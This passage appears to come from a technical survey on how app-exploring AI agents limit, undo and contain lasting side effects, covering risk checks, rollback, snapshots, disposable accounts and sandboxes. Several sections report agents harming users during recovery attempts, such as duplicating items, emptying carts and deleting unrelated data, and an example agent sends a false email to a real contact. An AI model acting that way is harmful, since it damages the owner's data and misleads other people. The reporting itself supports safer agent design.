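The 33% miss rate is about what Zheng and colleagues measured for HIGH-risk actions on unfamiliar kinds of websites. The comparison is loose because their test counted serious actions and the example counts every lasting change. Most of the 20 changes at a 10% miss rate may be trivial. But if five of the 200 controls would contact another person, the chance that the agent contacts someone is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

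Because of false alarms, the agent skips 306 harmless controls, or 17% of the harmless ones, and can learn what they do only by reading. It also skips the 180 controls that the check flagged correctly, which probably include functions that users want, such as saving and sending. In one of Lin and colleagues' groups of test tasks, the agent had to add or delete servers. If the blacklist excludes the delete button throughout exploration, the agent has to use it for the first time during real work.

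A single false alarm can hide much more than one function. Skipping a "Next" button may hide the rest of a form, and skipping "Create project" in an empty copy of GitLab would hide most of the site. The count of 306 leaves out any control that the agent never reaches because it skipped an earlier one.

Precision also depends on how common lasting changes are. If only 40 of the 2,000 controls would make one, the same check would catch 36 of them and flag about 333 harmless controls, so only about 10% of its warnings would be correct. WebOperator's 37% therefore may not carry over to an explorer, which tries a different mix of controls.

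Adjusting the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but the agent doesn't need the same threshold for every control. If C is the harm of a lasting change and V is the value of learning what the control does, pressing is worthwhile when

p × C < V

with C and V in the same units. The star in the mail app almost certainly makes a lasting change, but the harm is tiny, so the agent can press it. An unlabeled icon with a 2% chance of closing the account is probably not worth pressing. Nobody can measure C and V exactly, but even rough values are more useful than a rule that treats a star and an account closure alike.

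### Prediction in unfamiliar software

The less familiar the software is, the more an agent has to learn from exploration, and the less reliable its predictions are likely to be. InfraMind's blacklist depends on somebody knowing which controls are dangerous before exploration starts. Data center operators can supply this knowledge, but the only user of a small new app may not be able to.

Even people sometimes had to press a control to judge its risk. Zheng and colleagues gave annotators up to an hour to explore each website. The annotators carried out an action only if they could not judge its risk otherwise, and they could revise a label after seeing the result. A classifier trained on their labels benefits from what they learned by pressing controls, but only to the extent that the next application resembles the ones they explored.

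Many of the signs that a control will change something seem to carry over between applications. Labels such as "Delete", forms that end with a submit button, and POST requests appear in applications of every kind. Estimating a control's risk also requires less knowledge than understanding its function. An agent that doesn't know what "Reconcile" means in an accounting program may still expect a button with that name, at the end of a form, to save something. WebOperator's first check uses no knowledge of the particular site.

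WebGuard's results partly support this reply. Training on other websites raised the share of HIGH-risk actions the model recognized on social and entertainment sites from 22.3% to 66.8%, although the training data contained no sites of those kinds. The trained model also did about as well on rarely visited websites as on familiar ones, but that test is small. For an explorer, how unusual an application is therefore probably matters more than how few people use it. A popular service that follows its own conventions may be harder to judge than an obscure shop that works like other shops.

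Some of the controls an agent most needs to explore also lack the clues that carry over. An unlabeled icon has no text to interpret, and in specialist software its picture may not follow any convention used elsewhere. Lin and colleagues describe a commercial data center program with sidebar icons that even human operators struggle to understand without using them. Network traffic can't help with the first press either, because the agent sees a control's request only after pressing it.

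Once an agent has pressed a control, the resulting network traffic can help it predict what similar controls will do. If pressing the archive icon on one note sends a POST request, the agent can expect the same from the icon beside every other note. Ideally, the agent should make that first press on a harmless test note. It can then record the lasting change in its app document and leave the other notes alone.

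## Undoing changes after each step and cleaning up at the end

After an agent makes a lasting change, it can try to reverse the change before its next step, or carry on and clean up when the session ends. Either way, it has to restore the data as well as the screen.

### Four ways of going back

Suppose an agent is exploring a shared folder in a team's notes app. It opens a note called "Budget" and presses "Duplicate". The app adds a copy to the folder, notifies the colleagues who share it, and shows an "Undo" button for a few seconds. The agent can now go back in four ways.

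| Way back | What the agent does | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back button | Returns to the folder | The previous screen | The copy and the notification |
| The app's own undo | Presses "Undo" | The folder's contents | The notification |
| Compensating action | Deletes the copy | The folder's contents | The notification, a note in the trash and two entries in the activity log |
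| Replay from a known start | Opens the home page and repeats its earlier steps | The screen it wants to reach | The copy and the notification, plus a second copy if the route includes "Duplicate" |

The Back button is enough when the agent has only opened the wrong page. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), an agent shopping for shirts lands on the wrong page and decides to press the browser's Back button to return to its search results. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) describes a phone agent that opens a list of saved addresses by mistake while looking for a restaurant, notices the error and returns to its search. Neither mistake seems to have changed any saved data.

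*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from the state of the world, and calls an action a reversible if some second action a⁻¹ satisfies

a⁻¹ ∘ a ≡ id

An action a⁻¹ undoes an action a if carrying out a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as if the agent had done nothing. Pressing the Back button undoes opening a menu but not duplicating a note.

Correcting the agent's notes does not repair the account either. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) makes this point and adds that restoring the account may leave the agent remembering things that are no longer true. An agent that deletes the copy of "Budget" should therefore also remove any mention of that copy from its app document.

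### What a complete undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. In the 40-step mail session, the agent replaced the owner's signature with "John Doe, Sales". It can restore the old signature only if it copied the text before pressing "Save". Once an email goes out with the false signature, the third condition fails.

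*CoAgent* (2026) builds the recording step into each tool an agent uses. One part of the tool saves everything a later undo will need, another makes the change, and a third can reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and rows, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

Database researchers described a related method, the saga, in 1987. Each step of a long process has a compensating step, and if the process fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM applies this method to AI agents, and another called STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. The order can matter. The mail agent that put a message in a new "Projects" folder should move the message out before deleting the folder, because some apps delete a folder's contents along with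 it.

Other people may also build on a change before the agent reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else edited after the agent had. Restoring the saved file erased the other person's edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but left the file unchanged if both edits affected the same line.

In another test, the agent created a database table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table erased that row, but left the database exactly matching its original state. An agent that checks only whether the final state matches the original would count this as a success. The risk is greater in longer sessions because colleagues have more time to add to a test project or reply to a test comment.

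### WebOperator's backtracking

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator often has to return to an earlier page to try another route to its goal. Some earlier agents did this by resetting the website and replaying every step from the beginning. WebOperator uses a shorter route and checks it along the way:

1. As it moves forward, it stores the accessibility tree of each page and marks some pages as checkpoints. A checkpoint has a different address from the page before it and looks the same after a reload.
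2. To go back, it opens a second browser tab and loads the checkpoint closest to the page it wants.
3. It replays the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field.
4. Before each step, it compares the page with the stored version. The control it is about to use must still exist with the same role, label, value and state, and the elements around it must match.
5. If it finds a mismatch, it abandons the attempt and the original tab stays as it was. If everything matches, it continues from the restored page.

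WebOperator compares only the area around the control because real pages change constantly and the full page usually wouldn't match. On a site that changes a lot, even the partial comparison may fail every time, and the agent can then only move forward.

The second tab protects the agent's place on the screen, but both tabs normally use the same account, so replaying "Duplicate" in the second tab would make another copy. To prevent this, WebOperator drops all earlier pages after a lasting change and starts again from the current one. If it misses a change, however, the action stays in the route and may take effect again on every replay.

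This rule would hinder an agent that is exploring. In the mail app, starring a message would probably count as a lasting change, so the agent would discard every page it had planned to return to, including those with controls it had not yet tried. It could instead keep its map of the app and check each page again on the next visit.

Opening a page again from its address also discards unsaved text. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, an unsaved text field came back empty in all three. Reopening the closed tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in every browser. WebOperator can retype text it entered itself, but an agent in the owner's everyday browser might close a tab that contains the owner's half-written message.

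The success rates given earlier for 155 WebArena tasks come from a test in which Dihan and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time. The task counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before tree search | 85 | 54.84% |
| Plain tree search added | 80 | 51.61% |
| Checkpoints and handling of lasting changes added | 80 | 51.61% |
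| New policy for choosing actions added | 91 | 58.71% |
| Checked replay in a second tab added (full system) | 93 | 60.00% |

With plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer tasks, four of them on the copy of Reddit. Handling lasting changes recovered those four, but the agent lost four others on the map site, where tasks only read data and there is nothing to undo, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. The checked replay added only two tasks, which is weak evidence that it helps, even though the agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of the tasks it solved on the full benchmark. Success rates also don't measure what the agent left behind on the websites.

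### How often undo works

Researchers have rarely measured how well agents reverse their own changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works and reports that researchers almost never measure it as a capability. A few studies from 2026 do measure it, but none covers an exploration phase.

*BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes a desktop agent that backtracked in 35.8% of its tasks. Its attempts to backtrack reached a valid state 65.5% of the time, and more than 80% of the time in Chrome. A return took 2.72 steps on average. An agent can reach a valid state without undoing every saved change, so the share of complete restorations may be lower.

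*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested restoration more directly. Its system, TaskVM, classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When a user requests a rollback, TaskVM reverses its completed actions with ordinary clicks and typing, for example by clearing a checkbox or sending a cancellation message. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents succeeded in none of three and none of five trials, but they had no restore command. TaskVM also shows the user in advance which steps it cannot reverse.

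Six trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they allow a rough estimate. In the earlier example of 2,000 presses, each with a 2% chance of a lasting change, an explorer makes about 40 such changes. If it could reverse two thirds of them, about 13 would remain.

The repair can also do damage. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which agents wrote code to operate simulated apps, mostly a shopping app. In each case, the code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent then caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for their sampling method, the researchers estimate the rate at 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

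Twenty of the 30 agents duplicated something, six made a new mistake such as ordering the wrong product, and four destroyed data unrelated to the task. In three runs, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had items in it before the run. Agents rarely corrected such harm, which persisted in 49 of 51 cases across the whole sample. Only nine of the 200 runs that Trofimov and Novikov sampled used models from 2026, so current agents may do better. An agent cleaning up still needs a reliable way to tell its own objects from the owner's.

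*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark of 50 repair tasks. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employee data in a public channel of a mock version of the workplace messaging app Slack. In the run the paper describes, the agent deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, posts it in the correct private channel and explains the error to the people concerned.

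Human raters compared pairs of runs, and the results suggest that 67% of the time they would prefer an agent that uses a trained model to rank repair plans over the same agent without one. The benchmark therefore measures which repairs people prefer and does not report how often agents recover fully. The researchers also note that some harm cannot be fully repaired.

### One labeled test object

A paper from September 2026 describes a way of exploring that keeps the cleanup small. In it, Lee and colleagues present DroidTool, which gives phone agents tools that a language model has written. For comparison, they also built an agent that explores each app beforehand and writes a guide to it. The paper's appendix gives this agent three fixed assignments, each starting from a fresh launch of the app:

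1. Look around: reach the main screen and inspect the layout, the navigation, the content and the main controls.
2. Change one safe, reversible setting and confirm that the new value appears.
3. Find the main kind of object that users manage in the app, list the existing ones, then create, edit and delete one.

In the third assignment, the agent includes a label unique to that run in the new object's name, such as "Test note run-4821" in a notes app. The agent can then tell its own note from the owner's and refuse to delete anything without the label, which would guard against some of the destructive repairs that Trofimov and Novikov found. Because the label changes with each run, the agent can also tell today's test note from one that a failed session left last week.

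If the deletion fails or the agent runs out of steps, the note stays in the account and may sync to the owner's other devices. The owner can still find it by searching for the label, unless the agent removed the label when it edited the note, so it is safer to edit the text and not the name. Even a successful deletion may only move the note to the trash.

A label works only for things that have names. In the mail session, the agent could have labeled the "Projects" folder and the email to Tom, but not the star, the spam report or the switched-off alerts. It needs a list of those changes and the previous values. The second assignment also requires such a list, because confirming a setting's new value does not restore the old one.

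The recipe also works better in some apps than in others. A test note can stay private, but a messaging app's main object may be a message, and creating one can mean sending it. A developer could have the agent create, edit and delete a draft instead.

After the three assignments, a separate call to the language model turns the recordings into a guide. The guide lists safe inspection routes, which the model may include only if the agent followed them without changing anything. It also lists controls that may save, delete, send, share, buy, publish or grant permission, and marks screens the agent could not reach as gaps.

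The guide contains up to eight step-by-step procedures, each based on a run in which the agent visibly reached the goal. If the agent found no way to recover from an error in a procedure, the model must write "No verified recovery". The guide did not consistently improve performance on later tasks, but it shows an agent which buttons to be careful with.

### When to clean up

An agent should usually reverse a changed setting immediately, because it still has the old value and the app's "Undo" button may disappear within seconds. A setting left changed can also interfere with the rest of the session, as the sort order did in the mail app.

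The agent has more reason to keep test objects, such as a GitLab project, until the end, because deleting them also removes the screens that depend on them. But it then has to reserve some steps for the cleanup. If it has a limit of 40 steps and creates a project in step 39, it probably won't have enough steps left to delete it. After the cleanup, it should reload the app to check that the objects are gone, since a deleted item may vanish from the screen before the server has accepted the deletion.

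### What no cleanup reaches

Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's files and memory together to an earlier point, but it likewise can't undo network requests or calls to external services. It avoids repeating them by taking the results of earlier steps from a log instead of carrying out those steps again.

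Notifications are harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme rates a change by how well the agent can reverse it, ignoring any notification it triggers. Under this rule, moving a meeting and then moving it back could count as reversible even if every guest received two emails. Their draft ratings cover 536 tools that agents can call, and classify 203 as having some effect and 115 of those as irreversible. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance and made 67 stricter, partly because of different assumptions about what outsiders might see. Developers of exploring agents should count every notification as a side effect, including those caused by cleanup, such as a second email when the agent cancels a test invitation.

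Server logs will usually show both the original change and its reversal. An agent should not try to remove these entries, even if it has access, because the owner may need them to find out what it did. However, it can delete a video from a recommendation history if the service allows it. This may stop the video from influencing future suggestions, but the owner may already have followed earlier ones.

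The agent can only list changes like these for the owner. After the mail session, the list would include Priya's read receipt and the email to Tom, so that the owner could tell Tom there is no meeting.

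## Emulators, snapshots and disposable accounts

The agent in the mail app could not take back its email to Tom, but the email would have done no harm if Tom had been a test user on a private mail server. A developer can give the agent a copy of the device, account or server to explore, then reset or discard the copy.

### Four layers of containment

An emulator is software that imitates a device such as a phone, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Either gives the agent its own apps, files and settings, separate from those on the owner's device. The desktop snapshots in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) include the screen, memory and disk, so restoring one also brings back open windows and unsaved text.

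A disposable account keeps the agent away from the owner's data, but the agent still uses the live service. A private copy of the server also gives the developer control over the database, the other users and the server's rules. The table applies these layers to the team's notes app.

| Layer | What it holds | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator or virtual machine | The app and the settings saved on the phone | Every request the app sends to its server |
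| Snapshot | The phone as it was before the agent pressed "Delete" | Requests the app sent after the developer saved the snapshot |
| Disposable account | Test notes instead of the owner's notes | Invitations and messages to real people |
| Private copy of the server | All notes, users and activity logs | Email and payments, if the server has connections for them |

If one layer is missing, the others can fail to prevent damage. For example, if an agent exploring in an emulator is signed in to the owner's account and deletes a note, the note is also deleted from the server. Restoring the snapshot may bring the note back on the screen, but only until the app next syncs with the server.

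Some researchers build imitation websites instead of copying real ones. *SentinelBench* (2026) uses ten such web applications, each with its own server and database.

### InfraMind's snapshot algorithm

Lin and colleagues use snapshots to let their InfraMind agent press almost every control in data center management software. In simplified form, its breadth-first exploration works as follows:

```
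put the starting state in a queue

while the queue contains any states:
    take the oldest state, s, out of the queue
    if the agent has not explored s:
        mark s as explored
        save a snapshot of s
        for each clickable element on the screen:
            click it and observe the new state
            have a model describe what the element does,
                based on the screens before and after
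            record the click, the result and the description
            if the agent has not explored the new state:
                add the new state to the queue
            restore the snapshot of s
```

A depth-first version takes the newest state instead of the oldest.

Because the program's state is restored after each click, the agent tests every element on a screen from the same starting point. If one click removes a server from the program's inventory, the server is back before the agent clicks the next element. A new record exists only in the branch of exploration that created it, whereas an explorer that returns to a screen by replaying its steps may create the same record several times.

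The published pseudocode leaves out the step that moves the machine to the next state in the queue. After the last restore, the machine is still at s. A working version has to either save a snapshot when it first reaches each new state or repeat the clicks that lead there.

Restoring immediately can also hide slow effects. If a click starts an export that takes a minute, the restore removes the unfinished job, and the agent never sees the file. The agent also recognizes states by their appearance and a written description, so it may skip a screen that looks familiar but contains different data.

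The algorithm clicks elements but doesn't type, so it can open a form without learning what happens when someone fills it in. InfraMind partly addresses this in a second phase, where the agent lists typical tasks, attempts them in the virtual machine and stores the successful sequences of actions in a tree. When it later receives a real task, it looks up the shortest sequence that worked for a similar one.

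### What the evaluation shows

Lin and colleagues tested InfraMind on the open-source program OpenDCIM and on Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT. They wrote ten tasks for each program and gave every agent three attempts of up to 20 steps at each task. The table shows success rates, with the average number of steps in parentheses. Failed attempts count as 20 steps.

| Agent | OpenDCIM | EcoStruxure IT |
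|---|---|---|
| InfraMind with a 32-billion-parameter model | 83.3% (7.1) | 76.7% (7.5) |
| InfraMind with a 7-billion-parameter model | 80.0% (7.5) | 66.7% (8.6) |
| Agent S2 | 60.0% (12.9) | 33.3% (16.2) |
| OmniTool | 50.0% (11.5) | 36.7% (13.8) |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 43.3% (14.5) | 20.0% (16.7) |

The other agents are general-purpose systems that had not studied these programs beforehand, so the gap mainly shows how much preparation helps. They also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better even without preparation.

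Lin and colleagues then removed parts of InfraMind and repeated the OpenDCIM tasks:

| Version | 32-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Without planning from earlier attempts | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Without planning or exploration | 36.7% | 23.3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 attempts. Exploration without planning therefore added four or five successes, and planning added another ten to twelve. Knowing which sequences of steps had worked seems to have helped more than knowing what each icon does, although ten tasks in one program are not much to generalize from.

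Lin and colleagues did not test a version that explores without restoring snapshots, so their results don't show how much the snapshots helped the agent learn or how much damage they prevented.

### The cost of restoring

Suppose a program has 50 screens with 30 clickable elements each, and one restore takes 10 seconds. These figures are illustrative, since Lin and colleagues do not report restore times. The agent makes 1,500 clicks, and the restores alone take

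50 × 30 × 10 s = 15,000 s

or about 4.2 hours. At one second per restore, the total would be 25 minutes, and at one minute it would be 25 hours. Waiting for screens to load and for the model to describe each result takes additional time.

Snapshots also need storage. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which describes an agent that explores specialized desktop software, gives each virtual machine 8 gigabytes of memory by default. Saving all of that memory at each of 50 screens would take up to 400 gigabytes.

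Copying a desktop so that an agent can try several actions can take longer than choosing the actions. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, found that copying with a standard virtual machine or container tool was so slow that calls to the language model took less than half of the total time. (A container isolates programs without simulating a whole computer.) Their system, TClone, lets copies share memory until one of them changes it, and completed tasks up to 1.9 times as fast as the virtual machine.

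Another method is to save only what has changed since the last snapshot. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, mostly while the agent waits for the model's reply. It added 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

Developers can also restore only part of the state or save fewer checkpoints. The test environment in *MCPWorld* (2025) restores only an application's saved files, which is faster but does not bring back open windows or unsaved text. The agent in OS-Wizard loads the nearest of a few saved checkpoints, replays the remaining actions and compares screenshots to confirm that it has reached the intended state.

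An explorer could also restore only when a check of its traffic and stored data finds a lasting change. If a tenth of the 1,500 clicks needed a restore, the total would again be 25 minutes. But a change the check missed would stay in the machine and could affect what the agent sees after later clicks.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

A snapshot restores only the agent's side of a connection. Guo, Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report, but the corrections remain in the database. The agent may then correct the same records again.

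Restoring the device can also remove the agent's own record of an invitation it sent, while the colleague still has the link.

Exploration is riskier in data centers because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes to connected equipment. Suppose the software in the virtual machine controls a real server, and the agent presses the power button. The restored program may show the server as running until it next checks, but the server is off and its users have lost their connection. InfraMind therefore still needs its blacklist of dangerous controls.

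Logins can expire between saving a snapshot and restoring it. An app usually stores a token that proves the user has signed in, and the server may have cancelled or replaced that token in the meantime. The restored app then shows a login page. An agent comparing screens could wrongly conclude that its last click signed the user out.

Restoring a snapshot can cause similar confusion even when the login is valid. The checkpointing system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes network connections when it restores a container, so the browser must open new ones. Its developers compare what the agent sees before and after, but note that such tests cannot prove the states are equivalent when external services are involved.

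Developers can limit outside effects by controlling the network. Huang and colleagues state that TClone cannot roll back emails or online payments. They suggest restricting a copy's network access, holding back external actions or requiring approval for them. An agent with no network access will cause no remote side effects, but in many apps it will see little but error messages.

When Planarian rolls back, it also takes compensating actions on the remote side. It rejects any request it cannot undo. The prototype does this only for database commands that an agent sends through a dedicated tool, so it would not cover a button the agent clicks in an ordinary app. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

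### How test environments handle online apps

Researchers who test agents need the same starting state for every run, so their methods show where snapshots are enough. AndroidWorld, a widely used set of phone tasks, has no backend services, according to *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026). Even there, state can carry over when the same virtual phone runs many tasks. *ColorAgent* (2025) reports that the camera app could still be in video mode from an earlier run, so the researchers began resetting six apps before any task that used them.

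Online apps are harder to reset, and some researchers leave them out. When Lee and colleagues tested DroidTool, they dropped the Instagram and Walmart tasks from one of their benchmarks because remote servers control those apps and could make the results unstable. This left 119 tasks in that benchmark.

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) includes some online apps but avoids accounts. It uses apps such as Amazon and Citymapper, which offer many functions to guests, so that restoring an emulator snapshot is enough to reset them. An exploring agent could also use apps as a guest to learn search, filters and product pages, but it would learn little about orders, saved addresses or subscriptions, where mistakes do the most harm.

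*MAS-Bench* (2025) uses accounts on live services. One emulator snapshot contains 11 apps, with permissions already granted and test accounts signed in. In email tasks, messages go to test mailboxes that reply automatically, so the agent can get replies without involving a stranger. The paper describes the recommendations in these accounts as only "relatively stable".

They also state that actions such as adding an item to a cart never affect production systems. This is too strong, because a live shopping service usually stores a signed-in user's cart on its own server. Restoring the emulator doesn't empty that cart, so the next run may start with an item left over from the previous one.

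In *MobileWorld* (2025), the researchers instead run their own servers for some apps, including the team chat app Mattermost and the social network Mastodon. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which reviews several benchmarks, rates this setup as completely isolated from external services. The agent can post, invite and delete, and the researchers can check the result in the database. But this works only for apps whose server software is available, and most companies do not release theirs.

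*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses physical phones so that it can include popular Chinese apps that require a login or a lot of memory. An agent resets each app by undoing the original task, such as turning off a display mode that the test turned on. After each round, it performs 255 of these reset tasks and succeeds more than 90% of the time. A 90% success rate would leave about 25 changes in place.

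Wu and colleagues classify some tasks as impossible to reset, including irreversible actions and tasks that involve a server, and adjust the scoring for them. For example, a daily check-in also counts as complete if the app already shows "Signed in today". This keeps the score fair but leaves the account changed.

### Setting up a disposable account

Opening an account for an agent can be difficult. Many services require a phone number, and some limit how many accounts can share one. Banks must verify a customer's identity. Facebook bans fake accounts and asks people to use the name they go by in everyday life. A developer who invents a person to pass such a check breaks the service's rules, and the service may close the account while the agent is still exploring.

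A developer can set up a disposable account without using a false identity. Some services let a person open a second account or let a company create one for testing, and the developer can give it an honest name such as "Agent test". If a service allows neither, the developer needs another method. The explorer in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* ran with test accounts on controlled devices, and the framework has no means of bypassing login, payment or access controls.

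A disposable account may also lack the functions the owner needs. A free account can hide paid features or show only an advertisement for them. Starting a trial reveals more, but usually requires a payment card and may lead to a charge. A new user in an existing workspace may not see the administrator's pages. If the agent creates its own workspace, it often becomes the administrator and sees controls that the owner does not have as an ordinary member.

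New accounts are usually empty. In GitLab, this hid most of the functions that an explorer could otherwise find by following links. A developer can add test records beforehand, including unread messages, a shared document and an item in the trash. Two or three disposable accounts that share only with each other let the agent see what a recipient sees. For example, it can press "Share" in one account and check another for an email.

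An agent using a disposable account may still interact with real people. A social network can suggest strangers to follow, a seller may pack an order from an invented customer, and anyone who reads a page can see the public comments on it. A developer can reduce the risk by using a private workspace, an empty contact list and an address book that contains only the other test accounts.

Deleting a disposable account may not remove everything the agent created with it. Comments can remain under a deleted user's name, and invitations may stay in other people's inboxes. The agent should therefore clean up before the developer closes the account.

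### Vendor sandboxes and test tenants

Some companies offer official test environments, which an agent can use without pretending to be an ordinary customer. Those from the payments company Stripe accept special card numbers and move no money. Salesforce, which makes customer management software, lets many business customers create sandboxes that copy their setup and, in some versions, their data.

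A *tenant* is one organization's separate area within a shared online service. In a test tenant, a company can create invented employees with different roles and let the agent explore as each one. This solves several problems of a single disposable account, because the agent can see both administrators' and ordinary members' pages, and its invitations go to invented colleagues.

Developers still need to check that a sandbox is separate from live systems. A sandbox with copied customer records may contain real email addresses, and it may be connected to other systems, such as a delivery company's. Before the agent explores, the developer should replace those addresses or switch off outgoing email, and disconnect any live services. Copying customer data also gives the agent access to private information.

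Sandboxes are also not always available. A large business service is more likely to offer one than a small notes app, although the agent probably knows less about the notes app. Some vendors offer sandboxes only to paying customers, or only for their programming interface and not for the screens people use.

### What carries over to the real account

An agent that has explored a contained copy takes its app document to the owner's account, where many details can differ.

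| Difference | Correct note in the copy | In the owner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Archive" is in the menu beside each note | An update has moved it to the toolbar |
| Language | Press "Archive" | The button reads "Archivieren" |
| Permissions | "Delete workspace" is at the bottom of the settings | Only the administrator can see it |
| Data | The first suggested recipient is a test user | The first suggestion is the owner's manager |

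Differences between versions are common. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* compares how people complete 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44% of the tasks kept exactly the same sequence of steps. In the others, updates had added or removed steps, moved the starting point, renamed controls or introduced distractions. Snapshots make the mismatch worse because restoring one also restores the old version of the app.

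Some knowledge about apps lasts longer. MAS-Bench includes 88 shortcuts for common functions, such as links that open a particular page of an app. The shortcuts were tested on at least five versions of each app, released over six months, and all of them still worked. The functions were chosen for their stability, so this result doesn't contradict the 44%. It suggests that an app document should identify a control by its label, role and internal name, and not only by its place on the screen or in a sequence of clicks.

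In DroidTool, Lee and colleagues tested model-written tools in three ways before giving them to agents. Tools tested only against simplified imitation interfaces were the least reliable, running without an error in 74.9% of later calls. The figure was 78.8% for tools tested one at a time in an emulator and 90.2% for those tested there in related sequences, such as creating, reading and deleting the same record. Testing a complete sequence seems to matter more than using an emulator, which supports having an explorer create, edit and delete one test object.

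Notes that no longer fit the application can reduce performance. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors*, researchers gave two models notes from exploration for 144 phone tasks, some accurate and others containing deliberate errors. After ordinary training, both models' completion rates were 1.5 to 10.3 percentage points lower with the notes than without them, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then trained the models to decide whether to follow a note, use part of it or ignore it. With this training, the effect of the notes ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.7.

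None of these studies directly measures the move from a contained copy to the owner's account. A test would have to give an agent the same tasks in both places and record which notes failed and what changed in the owner's account.

Containment can also lead the agent to understate risks in its notes. If a developer switches off outgoing email in a test tenant, the agent may record that "Share" changes access without notifying anyone. In the real account, the same button could email the owner's entire team. The developer should tell the agent which effects the copy suppresses, so that the notes list them as unknown. Before the first real task, the agent can read the screen to check whether its notes match the owner's version, language and permissions. It can also ask the owner for approval before it first uses each control that contacts people, spends money or deletes data.

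## What automated app testing already learned about unsupervised clicking

For more than a decade, app developers have let software press buttons unsupervised to find crashes and other faults before users do. Most of these testing tools cannot tell "Save" from "Delete account", so testers developed safeguards that limit the damage even if the tool understands nothing about the app.

### How testing tools choose what to press

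Monkey, which Google supplies with its Android developer tools, sends pseudo-random taps, gestures and key presses to a phone. It does not look for buttons, and *Improving Mobile User Interface Testing with Model Driven Monkey Search* (2026) notes that most of its input does nothing in the app. According to Google's Android Developers site, the user sets the number of events, and Monkey normally stops early if the app crashes or freezes. Running it again with the same seed number produces the same sequence of events, which helps developers reproduce a crash.

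Model-based tools build a map of the app as they explore, with screens as states and actions as the links between them. DroidBot, one of these tools, prioritizes controls it has not yet tried. A related tool, Humanoid, uses a neural network trained on recordings of people using apps and favors the actions people tend to take.

The maps can miss lasting changes. Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015), in *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, point out that the model-based tools they reviewed record a new state only when the screen changes. If an action changes only the app's internal data, the tool treats it as irrelevant. Some exploring agents have the same weakness because they discard screenshots that hardly differ.

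Testing tools built on language models read the text on the screen. *Make LLM a Testing Expert* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents GPTDroid, which describes each screen to a language model, prompts it for the next operation and carries out the answer. If the model names a control that isn't there, GPTDroid prompts it to choose again. GPTDroid also records the functions it has tested, because a model that is given only recent steps tends to get stuck in one part of the app.

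DroidAgent goes further and sets its own tasks. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2023), in *Autonomous Large Language Model Agents Enabling Intent-Driven Mobile GUI Testing*, divide the work among four parts, each based on a language model:

1. The planner proposes a task, such as creating a flashcard, based on earlier tasks and the screens not yet visited.
2. The actor tries to complete it in at most 13 actions.
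3. The observer compares the screen before and after each action and describes the change.
4. The reflector judges whether the task succeeded and stores what it learned for the planner.

Calling a language model at every step is slow and expensive, so *LLMDroid* (2025) leaves most of the exploring to existing tools and uses a language model for guidance.

Researchers usually score these tools on code coverage (the share of the app's code that ran), the share of the app's activities they reached, or the number of distinct crashes they triggered. Deleting a record or messaging a stranger doesn't lower a tool's score, and if the app crashes while sending the message, that counts toward the crash total.

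### Why random input was hard to beat

Choudhary and colleagues ran seven testing tools on 68 Android apps, giving each tool ten one-hour runs per app. They could compare code coverage for six of the tools. Monkey and Dynodroid, another random tester that favors events relevant to the app, covered the most code on average. Monkey also found the most failures. Nearly all the tools reached their highest coverage within five to ten minutes, though those that often restarted their exploration took longer.

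The researchers gave each tool equal time rather than an equal number of actions, because they considered time the scarcest resource. This suits testers, for whom an extra tap hardly matters, but it also favors tools that tap quickly. Monkey waited 200 milliseconds between events, so it could send up to 18,000 in an hour. If one in 1,000 of those events made a lasting change, Monkey could make up to 18 such changes an hour.

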